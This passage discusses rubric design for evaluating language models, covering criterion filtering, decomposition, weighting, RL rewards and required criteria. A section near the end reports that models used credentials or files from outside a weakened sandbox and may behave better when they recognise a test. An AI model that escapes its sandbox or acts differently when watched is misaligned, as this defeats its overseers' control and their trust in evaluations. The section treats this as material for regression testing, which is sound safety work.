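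The comparison also shows that requiring unanimity improved the ranking only slightly, and less than selecting criteria with the information method did. Across 12 rubric sizes, the average correlation on the decision questions was about 0.91 for the information method, 0.85 for a random choice among criteria that passed the unanimity and distinguishability filters, and 0.83 for a random choice among all non-constant criteria.

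Most of the benefit seems to come from matching the difficulty of the criteria to the models' ability. Chen and colleagues compared the two-parameter model with a one-parameter version, in which criteria differ only in difficulty and all have the same discrimination. In five of the six datasets, the simpler model scored better on both of two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The five datasets that compared systems had at most 15 systems each, too few to estimate a separate discrimination for each criterion. If all criteria have the same discrimination, the information a criterion provides depends only on how close its difficulty is to a model's ability.

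A team with a dozen models could therefore get much of the same effect with a spreadsheet, by keeping criteria that a moderate share of the models pass and adding a few easier and harder ones. It would still have to check separately for inverted criteria.

The selection worked less well on harder comparisons. On the legal tasks, the average correlation was only 0.32, compared with 0.21 for a random choice. Giving less credit for repeated information improved on taking the most informative criteria by less than 0.01, and the improvement was significant only in the two financial datasets. The smaller panels of six systems separated into only one or two groups.

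### Testing the filters on models they did not use

Criteria chosen using a set of models may fit those models too closely. Luan and colleagues tested this by holding out three of their ten products at a time, which can be done in 120 ways. Each time, they chose criteria using the other seven products and then ranked all ten. The rank correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.978 and never fell below 0.891.

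This average makes the test look harder than it was, because deleting criteria that are constant across seven products cannot change the pooled order of those seven. Only the placement of the three held-out products was tested. Those three kept their order relative to one another in 112 of the 120 splits, which is a more useful result than the average, since a random order would match in only about 20. However, the language models had written the criteria after reading all ten products' reports, so the held-out products were not entirely new to the rubric.

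Leaving out one judge at a time also made little difference. The rank correlation with the full panel was 0.988 in all three cases, and the only change was that ChatGPT and Qwen swapped places. Their original order was not meaningful, because the two products differed by about one criterion out of 2,600.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues measured Prosa's gains on the same 16 models and three judges that they had used for filtering. This reuse matters most for the misaligned criteria, because deleting them can create a gap between equal models. Suppose three equal models are judged on thousands of criteria, and each verdict is an independent 50-50 chance. Two models finish slightly ahead of the third by chance. About one criterion in eight will show the misaligned pattern, in which both leaders fail and the last model passes. After the filter removes those criteria, the leaders pass about 57%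 of the remaining ones and the last model passes about 43%, so the filter has created a gap of 14 points.

Prosa's 16 models clearly differ, and the spread of their scores grew less than it would have from deleting constant criteria alone, so this effect cannot explain most of the gain. But the effect could have helped the judges agree on the order of two nearly equal models, the only disagreement the filters resolved. Running the filters on half the models and measuring the gaps and agreement on the other half would show whether the improvement carries over.

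## Splitting, sharpening or reweighting a criterion instead of deleting it

A criterion that every model passes may be too coarse to show real differences. *RuACT* (2026), a study of rubrics as training signals, took criteria that all eight of a model's responses to a prompt had passed and had a separate judge rescore those responses from 0 to 1. The scores varied for 71% of these criteria. Some of this variation may be noise from the judge, but the scores varied for only 29% of the criteria that all eight responses had failed. A more precise version of a coarse criterion might capture differences that would be lost by deleting it.

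If every model scores the same on a criterion, changing its weight cannot separate them, because they all earn the same points for it at any weight. Reweighting only changes the balance among criteria that already separate models.

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, automated the rewriting of coarse criteria. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), builds a rubric for each prompt:

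1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro write four responses each. A language model reads the prompt and the eight responses and proposes criteria.
2. A judge checks every criterion against the eight responses. If more than two satisfy a criterion, the language model splits it into narrower ones.
3. One filter drops criteria that favour a response from the weak model Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o. Another drops criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
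4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A weighting formula reduces the influence of criteria that correlate strongly with one another.

On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, mostly within three rounds. Shen and colleagues then tested whether the rubrics helped a judge pick the better of two responses. They used two benchmarks: JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has 10,200 pairs with human preferences.

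| Rubric | GPT-4o as judge, JudgeBench | GPT-4o as judge, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B as judge, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B as judge, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, correlation-adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

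Rubrics written without seeing responses were worse than no rubric. Letting the language model see sample responses accounted for 11.2 of the 17.7 points that GPT-4o gained on JudgeBench. In the other three columns, sample responses alone left accuracy slightly lower than using no rubric, so the whole gain came from splitting, filtering and weighting.

The PPE results are stronger evidence than the JudgeBench results. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 2.4 points. Shen and colleagues also tried four stopping points on JudgeBench before settling on 15 rejections, which scored best. The choice of sample responses affected accuracy far more than the stopping point did. When GPT-4o wrote all the sample responses, JudgeBench accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.3%.

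The theory behind the method also shows when splitting is useless. Suppose each of *m* criteria leans towards the better response by the same average amount μ, with noise of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between the noise in any two criteria. The chance that the rubric picks the wrong response is then at most

exp(−*m*μ² / (2σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ])).

The factor *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] is the equivalent number of independent criteria, as in the earlier calculation for duplicates. Going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples this number if ρ is 0, but raises it only from 1.75 to 1.90 if ρ is 0.5. Splitting a criterion into near-copies therefore adds judge calls but very little independent information.

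### One vague criterion split into three

Suppose the rubric for the warfarin question includes the criterion "Explains the danger clearly", worth three points. Eight models, A to H, all pass it. The team replaces it with three narrower criteria worth one point each.

| Criterion | Verdicts, A to H | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the danger clearly | 11111111 | 1.00 |
| Names the stomach or gut as a likely site of bleeding | 11111100 | 0.75 |
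| Gives at least one sign of internal bleeding, such as black stools | 11101000 | 0.50 |
| Includes a warning that even a few days of ibuprofen raise the risk | 10010000 | 0.25 |

The original criterion separates none of the 28 pairs of models. The three new criteria give totals of 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which separate 21 pairs. Together they are still worth three points, so the explanation of the danger counts as much as before. If each had kept the original three points, the topic's weight would have unintentionally tripled.

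A language model might also have proposed "Mentions stomach bleeding", which repeats an existing criterion, or "Avoids medical terms", which the weaker models might pass more often. RRD's filters should catch both. But the filter that uses Llama3-8B relies on the stronger model giving the better response. Shen and colleagues recommend switching it off for qualities such as caution, brevity and refusals, where people may prefer the weaker model's behaviour.

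RRD would split the first two new criteria again, because six of the eight models pass the first and four pass the second. Further rounds of splitting can produce criteria that describe a quirk of one sample response, such as listing black stools before bruising. Shen and colleagues call this over-decomposition and rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to limit it. A team comparing models can stop earlier, since pass rates of 0.75 and 0.50 are already useful.

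A narrow criterion can lose the context that made it clear. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited good responses to break known criteria, then asked judges to find exactly the broken ones. When a response broke a single criterion, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 26.8% of cases if it saw each criterion alone, and in 30.8% if it also saw the criterion's broader headings. Judges did worse when they checked the headings first and skipped everything under a heading that looked fine. For responses with faults under several headings, this cut DeepSeek's success from 23.9% to 16.4%. It is therefore better to show the judge the original broad criterion as context and still have it check every narrow one.

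### Telling excellent responses from very good ones

The models in a comparison are often all competent, so criteria that only catch poor responses leave them tied. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where a model receives a reward for each response and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, training weights a response with reward *u* in proportion to exp(*u*/β), where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of responses carries 63% of the total weight, so misordering the best responses does much more harm than misordering poor ones.

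Their remedy starts with a pool of strong responses to each prompt, up to 16 in the most varied version. GPT-4.1 compares the two responses that score highest under the current rubric and revises the rubric to reflect how they differ. In one medical example, two responses about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The revision added a criterion that the response must mention urgent imaging, such as a CT scan, to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did. The prompt for writing rubrics includes the rule of thumb that a model should fail about half the criteria, which is close to the pass rate at which a pass/fail criterion has the most variance.

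Zhang and colleagues compared rubric scores with a reference judge's preferences on 1,000 prompts, counting ties as errors. After four rounds of revising the rubrics by comparing responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 49.2% on pairs of strong responses, but only from 66.2% to 68.9% on pairs of weak ones. A single round with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy on strong pairs to 45.8%, compared with 42.2% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The revisions therefore helped most where the original rubrics were least accurate, although the revised rubrics still didn't identify the preferred response in about half of the strong pairs.

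In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, this method reached 67.6% on JudgeBench with GPT-4o as judge, about six points below RRD.

### Checking the meaning of a new criterion first

Choosing new criteria purely because they separate responses lets in criteria that don't fit the task. Qian and colleagues generated several rewrites of each criterion and picked those that best separated six sample responses and on which two judges gave similar scores. Of the chosen rewrites, 17.84% failed a check of whether they fitted the task.

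Applying that check before looking at the scores removed the invalid rewrites and kept part of the gain in discrimination. On 750 pairs of responses, the average accuracy of two judges was 48.1% with the original criteria, 49.0% with rewrites chosen by their scores, and 49.9% with rewrites that were checked first and then chosen by their scores. These differences are weak evidence because they are about as large as the sampling error. The share of invalid rewrites is a better reason to read each new criterion before testing it.

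### Weights based on spread

Some methods keep every criterion and give more weight to those on which responses differ. DIVA (Cook and colleagues, 2026) weights each criterion's score by its variance across responses, according to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. POW3R (Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human weights but rescales them by the contrast between responses.

For pass/fail criteria with pass rate *p*, the simplest weight based on variance is

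*w* = *p*(1 − *p*),

divided by the sum over all criteria. A weight in the spirit of POW3R comes from *RuACT*, which uses it as a baseline and describes it as a simplified version of the idea:

*w* = (original weight) × (1 + 4η*p*(1 − *p*)), with η = 0.5.

This leaves a constant criterion at its original weight and raises that of a criterion with a 50% pass rate by half. Here is what both formulas do to three criteria for the warfarin question:

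| Criterion | Points | Pass rate | Share of the score by points | Share by variance | Share by contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the warning about bleeding | 10 | 0.95 | 62.5% | 10.4% | 57.5% |
| Offers paracetamol | 5 | 0.80 | 31.3% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Suggests resting in a quiet room | 1 | 0.50 | 6.3% | 54.6% | 7.9% |

The variance weight makes a trivial suggestion worth five times as much as a warning that could save the patient's life, only because models differ on the suggestion. The main objection to weights based on spread is that they replace a judgement about what matters with a measure of what helps to rank models. They also depend on the panel of models, so adding a weak model that omits the warning would change every other model's score. The main objection applies much less to the contrast weight because it adjusts the experts' points only slightly.

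The variance weight also penalises easy criteria twice. If verdicts on different criteria are independent, a criterion contributes *w*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total. With equal weights, a criterion with a pass rate of 0.95 already contributes only 19% as much as one with a pass rate of 0.50, and the variance weight reduces this to 0.7%.

The ideal weight can even be higher for an easy criterion. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* derives the weights that make a total most sensitive to small differences in quality, assuming that all the criteria measure a single quality. By its formula, a criterion that a response has a 95% chance of passing deserves about 1.4 times the weight of one with a 50% chance and the same discrimination, because failing an easy criterion is such a strong sign of a poor response. (If most of the failures are judging errors, the discrimination is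 low and so is the ideal weight.)

The same paper trained models with several weighting methods and measured the share of available rubric points they earned, averaged over four datasets. Fixed weights gave 73.8%, POW3R 74.7% and DIVA 73.1%. Each method had only one training run, so differences of less than a point from fixed weights are weak evidence, but they give no reason to prefer weighting by variance to weighting by expert judgement.

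### Weights that allow for overlap

RRD's weights address a different problem, the overcounting of a topic that several criteria cover. The weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria and **1** is a vector of ones. For two criteria that correlate at 0.9 and a third that is uncorrelated with both, all with the same variance, the weights are proportional to 0.73, 0.73 and 1. The overlapping pair then counts 1.45 times as much as the third criterion, instead of twice as much with equal weights.

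The formula also has the side effect of weighting unrelated criteria by one divided by their standard deviation, so a criterion with a pass rate of 0.95 gets 2.3 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.50. Simple variance weighting would give it about a fifth of the other criterion's weight. A team that adopts a published formula should therefore first calculate how the formula would weight the team's most important criteria.

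The evidence for these weights is mixed. The weights improved on equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points in tests by Shen and colleagues. Qian and colleagues kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and replaced a language model's importance ratings with the same formula. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point with one judge and rose by 0.27 points with another. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, the choice of criteria mattered more than the method of combining them.

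### Criteria as training rewards

Constant criteria are a bigger problem when the rubric supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. In the widely used method GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a model writes a group of responses to one prompt, often eight, and a judge scores each against the rubric. The training signal for response *i* is its advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

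Suppose four responses earn 2, 1, 1 and 0 points. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely. Adding a criterion that all four pass changes the points to 3, 2, 2 and 1 but leaves the advantages the same. Deleting that criterion would widen the gaps between percentage scores, but it doesn't change the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the widening.

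A constant criterion therefore doesn't guide the model's training. If all the responses fail, the group contains no example of a pass to learn from, and if they all pass, the criterion doesn't reward further improvement on that point.

Constant criteria are also more common in training than in most evaluations, because all the responses in a group come from the same model. *RuACT* recorded 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs while training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. All eight responses passed in 35.7% of the pairs and all eight failed in 25.2%, so 60.9% did not distinguish between the responses. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, the share was between 52.3% and 80.5%, depending on the model and dataset. Groups of eight exaggerate the problem, because a criterion with a true pass rate of 95% will look constant in 66% of them.

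A criterion that every response passes can still be worth keeping in the reward. If the model later starts to fail it, the verdicts will differ again and training will push the model back toward passing, which can't happen if the criterion has been deleted.

### How often rubrics stop separating responses

If all the responses in a group get the same total reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often this happens when one model learns both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics. They first trained Qwen3-8B with an existing method that switches between the two tasks on a fixed schedule. On 100 test prompts, 27–32% of groups had identical rewards up to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000.

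The RACE method decides what to do with each group of responses by looking at both the rewards and the responses themselves. If the rewards barely differ and the responses are nearly the same in wording and meaning, RACE skips the group. If the rewards barely differ but the responses do, it treats the rubric as the problem and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The model is later trained to write rubrics that widen the gap between them. The old rubric determines which response counts as better, so if it ranked the two wrongly, a new rubric can reinforce the mistake.

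Under RACE, 24.5% of 32,653 groups had identical rewards within the group, and this share showed no upward trend. Under the fixed schedule, the share was 27–32% over the same range of steps. The gap is wider when the methods are compared after the same number of steps spent on answering prompts. After 500 such steps, the share was 22.4% under RACE (step 700 overall) and 44% under the fixed schedule (step 1,000 overall). The average spread of rewards within groups still shrank slightly under RACE, from 0.073 to 0.064.

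In 95.5% of RACE's groups with identical rewards, every response scored at least 0.8 out of 1. In only 2.2% did every response score 0.2 or less. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewards collapse because every response satisfies all the criteria. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, without recording whether each criterion was met. The judge was also a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a lenient judge would produce the same pattern.

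The rubrics did become more precise. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the fixed-schedule model wrote criteria such as identifying a method of maximising the area. RACE's rubric required the answer of 144 square units and an explanation of why the largest rectangle is a square.

### Retiring passed criteria and refining them

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the rubric into a fixed set of base criteria for each prompt and a pool of up to ten extra criteria, which the model writes after comparing its own responses. When every response satisfies a criterion in the pool, the method removes it to make room for a new one. The base criteria stay even if every response satisfies them.

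New criteria earn a reward for separating the current responses, but they must also pass a validity check and agree with other newly written sets of criteria. All these requirements seem to matter. Without the reward for separating responses, the trained model's HealthBench score fell from 45.1 to 38.9, the largest drop on that benchmark from removing any one part. Without the validity check, its score on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, fell from 53.8 to 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3. Human annotators judged 39% of the criteria in that version's pool invalid, compared with 5% in the full version. Many of the invalid criteria contained factual errors or required a particular style or length.

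When all eight responses pass a criterion, *RuACT* has a language model propose five narrower versions and keeps up to three that at least one response passes and at least one fails. The original criterion keeps half its weight and the narrower versions share the other half, so the topic's total weight doesn't change.

Most criteria written to be harder still failed to separate responses. Of 93,523 proposed versions, 64.1% got the same verdict on all eight responses. As the model improved, the share of versions that every response passed rose from 43% to 54%.

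When all the responses fail a criterion, the method adds that criterion to the prompt of a copy of the model. In a test of 100 such cases, this raised the pass rate from 1% to 91%, so the model could meet the criterion but rarely did so unprompted. If the copy's response scores higher overall than all eight ordinary responses, the model learns to imitate the copy without seeing the criterion. The copy's response did so only 45% of the time, because meeting one criterion often meant doing worse on others.

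After training, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.1% on four medical and science benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for ordinary GRPO and 57.3% for the contrast weights. A control experiment is more relevant to evaluation. Across 300 groups, the original criteria gave the two responses different rewards in 66% of pairs and agreed with a separate judge's ranking 57.7% of the time. With the narrower criteria, these figures rose to 89% and 60.8%. When *RuACT* shuffled the narrower criteria so that they no longer matched the originals, they separated 90% of pairs, but agreement with the judge fell to 53.6%. Irrelevant criteria can therefore separate more responses and still make the scores worse.

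### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Rubric Response Theory, the method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, doesn't add up points at all. It treats each response as a test taker and estimates its quality with item response theory:

1. A small network reads the prompt and the criteria and predicts how difficult and how discriminating each criterion is.
2. The judge gives its verdicts on the response.
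3. The method finds the quality that best explains the whole pattern of passes and fails, with a pull towards the average.
4. This estimate becomes the reward, and the network updates its predictions from the new verdicts.

Two responses with equal points can therefore get different rewards. Suppose three criteria have equal discrimination and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that passes only the two easier criteria gets a quality estimate of 0.34. One that passes only the two harder criteria gets 0.25, because failing an easy criterion lowers the estimate heavily. These figures use the normal curve for the chance of passing. With the logistic curve from the earlier sections, the two responses would get equal estimates.

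With Qwen3.5-4B, the method raised the average share of satisfied criteria on four datasets by 1.7 points over GRPO with fixed weights. The gain was larger, 2.8 to 5.6 points, on medical and science criteria that the untrained model often failed. But on two other models, the overall differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points.

Each condition had only one training run, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs. Guan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times per condition and found standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.3 points on single benchmarks. If the variation is similar here, an average gain of 1.7 points over four datasets is probably not just luck. A stronger reason to doubt the gain is that the other two models did not improve.

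The method can also reduce judge calls by repeatedly choosing the criterion that is most informative about the current responses and updating its estimates after each choice. With half the criteria judged, its average score was within 0.1 points of GRPO with all criteria judged, and about 1.2 points below its own score with full judging. Choosing half the criteria at random lowered GRPO's score by 2.3 points. Choosing them by informativeness roughly halved the judging time and reduced the total time per training step by 24–29% on the medical and science datasets.

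Like other uses of item response theory, the method assumes a single underlying quality and ignores the points that experts assigned. In the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, the model trained with this method still earned more of those points than the one trained with GRPO, but the formula does not guarantee this.

### Using these methods in an evaluation

A team comparing models can reuse the rewriting steps almost unchanged. It can start from strong and varied responses, check what each new criterion means, and divide the original weight among the narrower versions. RACE's check on the responses is also useful, because a sharper criterion can't separate two tied models if their responses are nearly identical.

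A criterion is useful in training if it separates eight responses by the same model, because the model can learn from its better attempts. This test is not enough for an evaluation, because random verdicts would pass it on nearly every group of eight. The team needs to use the variance between models or the item-rest correlation instead.

Weights and criteria that change during training are even harder to transfer to an evaluation. GRPO compares responses only within a group, so the rubric can change at every step without making earlier comparisons unfair. But an evaluation usually has to compare a new model with earlier scores, so after splitting or reweighting a criterion, the team must regrade the old responses with the new rubric or report the two versions separately.

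How well a scorer picks better responses is also poor evidence of how well it works for training. Chen and colleagues compared RACE with Skywork-RM-V2, a model that scores responses directly without a rubric. Skywork was far more accurate at picking better responses on the RewardBench2 test (86.4% against 49.2%). But the model trained on Skywork's scores averaged 63.5% on eight benchmarks, while the model trained with RACE's rubrics averaged 73.0%.

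## When a criterion that every model passes should stay

Some criteria that every model passes are still needed to decide whether a model is fit for use, even though item analysis flags them as uninformative. Driving examiners likewise check that candidates stop at red lights, though nearly all of them do, because the test exists to keep unsafe drivers off the road. It would do that less well if examiners dropped every check that most candidates pass.

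### Tests that rank and tests that check a standard

The American psychologist Robert Glaser brought the term "criterion-referenced" into wide use with a 1963 article, *Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes*. He argued that a test for judging a course needs different items from a test for ranking its students. The most useful items for judging a course are those that students fail before it and pass after it, even if they don't separate the students at either time.

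Suppose 4 of 30 students pass an item before a course and all 30 pass it afterwards. In the scores from after the course, the item's discrimination index is zero and its item-rest correlation is undefined. But the pass rate has risen by 0.87, so the item is sensitive to what the course teaches.

James Popham and Theodore Husek applied this reasoning to item analysis in *Implications of Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (1969). The standard statistics depend on differences between test takers, so they look worst when everyone has mastered the material. Popham and Husek concluded that developers should keep an item that fails to discriminate if it covers an important part of the standard being tested. They still treated negative discrimination as a warning that an item might be faulty.

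Older models can serve as a comparison group for a rubric, much as students who haven't taken a course can for its exam. If last year's models often fail a criterion and this year's always pass, the constant score reflects real progress. If no model has ever failed the criterion, someone should check that failing it is possible before deciding whether to keep it.

### The cost of keeping a constant criterion

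The usual objection to keeping a criterion that every model passes is that it costs money to grade and shrinks the percentage gaps between models. The cost can be considerable, since a single criterion takes 18,000 verdicts if 20 models give three responses to each of 100 prompts and three judges grade every response.

Evaluators can reduce the work of grading a criterion without deleting it. A ranking needs verdicts on every model in the panel, but a check against a standard is only necessary for models that someone might deploy. With two finalists, the same criterion takes 1,800 verdicts. Some criteria also don't need a language model as judge. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends grading with ordinary code wherever possible. For example, a short program can check whether a reply is in English.

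The shrinking gaps are a problem only if the team adds all the criteria into one total. The compromise is to report the required criteria separately. Suppose a hospital has 20 required criteria and 20 that it uses only to compare models:

| | Required criteria met | Comparison criteria met | Score if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 77.5% |
| Model B | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 82.5% |

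Model B has the best pooled score, but the hospital shouldn't deploy it if the criterion it fails is the warning about bleeding. The pooled score would hide that failure. Anthropic's guide describes three ways to combine checks: require a weighted total to reach a threshold, require every check to pass, or mix the two. The hospital can use a mixture, rejecting any model that fails a required criterion and ranking the rest by their comparison scores.

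A strict rule like this is sensitive to judging errors. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of good responses on each criterion, and the errors are independent, a perfect response will fail at least one of 20 required criteria 18% of the time. A person should read the failures before the hospital rejects a model because of them.

Required criteria also need more responses than comparison criteria do. It takes about 300 passes in a row to be 95% confident that a model's failure rate is below 1%. A team that saves money by dropping unimportant criteria may want to spend some of it on these extra responses.

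### Capability tests that become regression tests

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its advice on testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. *Capability* tests should start with a low pass rate, because they target tasks that the agent struggles with. *Regression* tests check that the agent can still do what it could before. Their pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop suggests that something has broken.

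The guide says that once an agent has improved, capability tests with high pass rates "can 'graduate' to become a regression suite", which the team runs continuously to check whether the agent still does the task reliably. It also says, "An eval at 100% tracks regressions but provides no signal for improvement." Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs separate suites for quality and for regressions.

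Once a test moves to the regression suite, only harder tasks can measure further progress. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5, because Qodo's tests allowed a single attempt at each coding task and did not capture the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new set of tests for agents, which showed the progress much more clearly.

Deleting criteria that every model passes can also do harm while a team is still improving a system, because the team will optimise for the criteria that remain. Anthropic ran into this kind of problem when it tested web search in its chatbot, which should search for the weather but answer "Who founded Apple?" from memory. If every version passes the second kind of question and the team deletes those questions, a later version could search for everything and still get a perfect score. Anthropic kept both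 kinds in its tests.

Differences near the ceiling can matter a great deal to users. For agents that must be consistent, the guide suggests reporting the chance that *k* attempts all succeed. A model that includes the bleeding warning 99% of the time has a 61% chance of including it in all of 50 replies, compared with only 22% for a model that includes it 97% of the time. A difference of two percentage points might therefore matter to the hospital, but this calculation adds no evidence that the pass rates really differ.

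Criteria that every model fails are more suspect. According to the guide, when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. If the task is sound and the criterion is essential, no model in the panel meets the standard. The hospital needs to know that, even though the criterion can't help it choose between the models.

### A safety measure that hardly separates two models

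Agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on Anthropic's tests of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

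This measure is almost no help in deciding which of the two newer models is better. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would require roughly 120,000 scenarios per model, while about 20 per model are enough to tell either of them from Mythos 5. If only the newer models were compared, the measure would therefore look useless, and a filter might remove it. The rubric would then fail to detect a return to 39% in the next model.

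A regression test needs a rule for when to investigate a result. Suppose a team runs 100 scenarios on each new model and investigates any model that uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox in eight or more of them. A model with a true rate of 3% would trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time. The rule would catch a rise to 10% about 79% of the time and would almost never miss a return to 39%. Anthropic runs a weakened-sandbox test called Siren on new Claude models before deployment (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, 2026).

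A criterion can reveal a relapse only if the judge can fail responses that don't meet it. The lenient judge from the earlier example passes 95% of responses that meet a criterion and 80% of those that don't. If a model that always met the criterion starts to meet it only 60% of the time, the observed pass rate falls only from 95% to 89%. Testing the judge with damaged responses therefore matters even more for a constant criterion that the team keeps than for one it deletes.

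Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which is separate from the sandbox figures. Anthropic analysed the models' internal state and linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The low sandbox rates could therefore understate what the models would do in real work, and running more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't show whether they do.

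### Asking experts whether a criterion matters

The sandbox measure and "Answers in English" can both have nearly constant scores. No statistic based on those scores shows which is more important, so somebody has to judge that from the content of the criteria.

The industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarise such judgements in 1975. Each member of a panel of experts says whether an item is essential. If *N* experts vote and *n* of them call the item essential, its *content validity ratio* is

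CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. Five doctors might vote like this on criteria for the warfarin question:

| Criterion | Votes for "essential" | Content validity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the warning about bleeding | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Includes advice to seek emergency care if the headache followed a blow to the head | 4 of 5 | 0.6 |
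| Offers paracetamol | 3 of 5 | 0.2 |
| Suggests resting in a quiet room | 1 of 5 | −0.6 |
| Runs to more than 300 words | 0 of 5 | −1.0 |

The doctors don't need to see any responses, so they can vote before the team runs any models. Voting first prevents them from calling a criterion essential because their favourite model passes it.

If the five doctors voted by tossing a coin, four or more would call a given criterion essential 19% of the time, and all five would do so 3% of the time. A ratio of 0.6 from such a small panel is therefore fairly weak support. The ratio also counts votes without measuring how strongly the experts feel. "Answers in English" and the bleeding warning could both get 1.0, even though only the warning could save the patient's life.

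### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality*, used Lawshe's ratio as one of several measures that assess a rubric from its text and weights, without model responses. They also listed nine kinds of failure, based on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. The examples below are invented for the warfarin question.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
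|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The criterion uses a vague term of praise without defining it | "Gives a clear explanation" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge has to check a fact without a reference answer or source | "States the correct maximum dose of paracetamol" |
| Non-atomic criterion | One verdict covers several requirements | "Warns about bleeding and offers paracetamol" |
| Missing criterion | No criterion covers something the prompt asks for | Nothing checks whether the response says if the father can take ibuprofen |
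| Rigid criterion | The criterion is stricter than the prompt | "Uses the exact phrase 'increased risk of bleeding'" |
| Redundant criteria | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Warns about bleeding" and "Says that bleeding is more likely" |
| Hackable rubric | A response can earn a top score through padding | "Lists at least ten side effects" |
| Misaligned criterion | The criterion grades a different task | "Explains how warfarin was discovered" |
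| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor criteria outweigh an essential one | Ten points for headings and one for the bleeding warning |

None of the nine labels covers failure to separate models. The instructions for the "hackable" label refer annotators to a "Low Signal" label for generic rubrics that don't discriminate, but that label isn't among the nine. A hackable or misaligned criterion can separate models very well, so a team that relies on discrimination statistics could easily keep one.

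To test whether their measures could identify these failures, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional tasks and half for command-line tasks. They damaged the criteria in eight of the nine ways, leaving out miscalibrated weighting. A language model rewrote, merged or duplicated criteria for seven of the eight, and a program deleted criteria for the eighth, missing criteria. They applied each kind of damage to half the criteria in each of the 60 rubrics, which gave 480 damaged versions. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made versions with a quarter of the criteria damaged and versions with three-quarters damaged, which added 240 for a total of 720.

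GPT-5.5 then produced 17 measurements for each rubric before and after the damage. From the changes in these measurements, a simple statistical classifier correctly identified the kind of damage in 75.0% of the 480 half-damaged versions, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It mostly confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, and misaligned criteria with rigid ones. Treating each of these pairs as one kind raised its accuracy to 89.4%.

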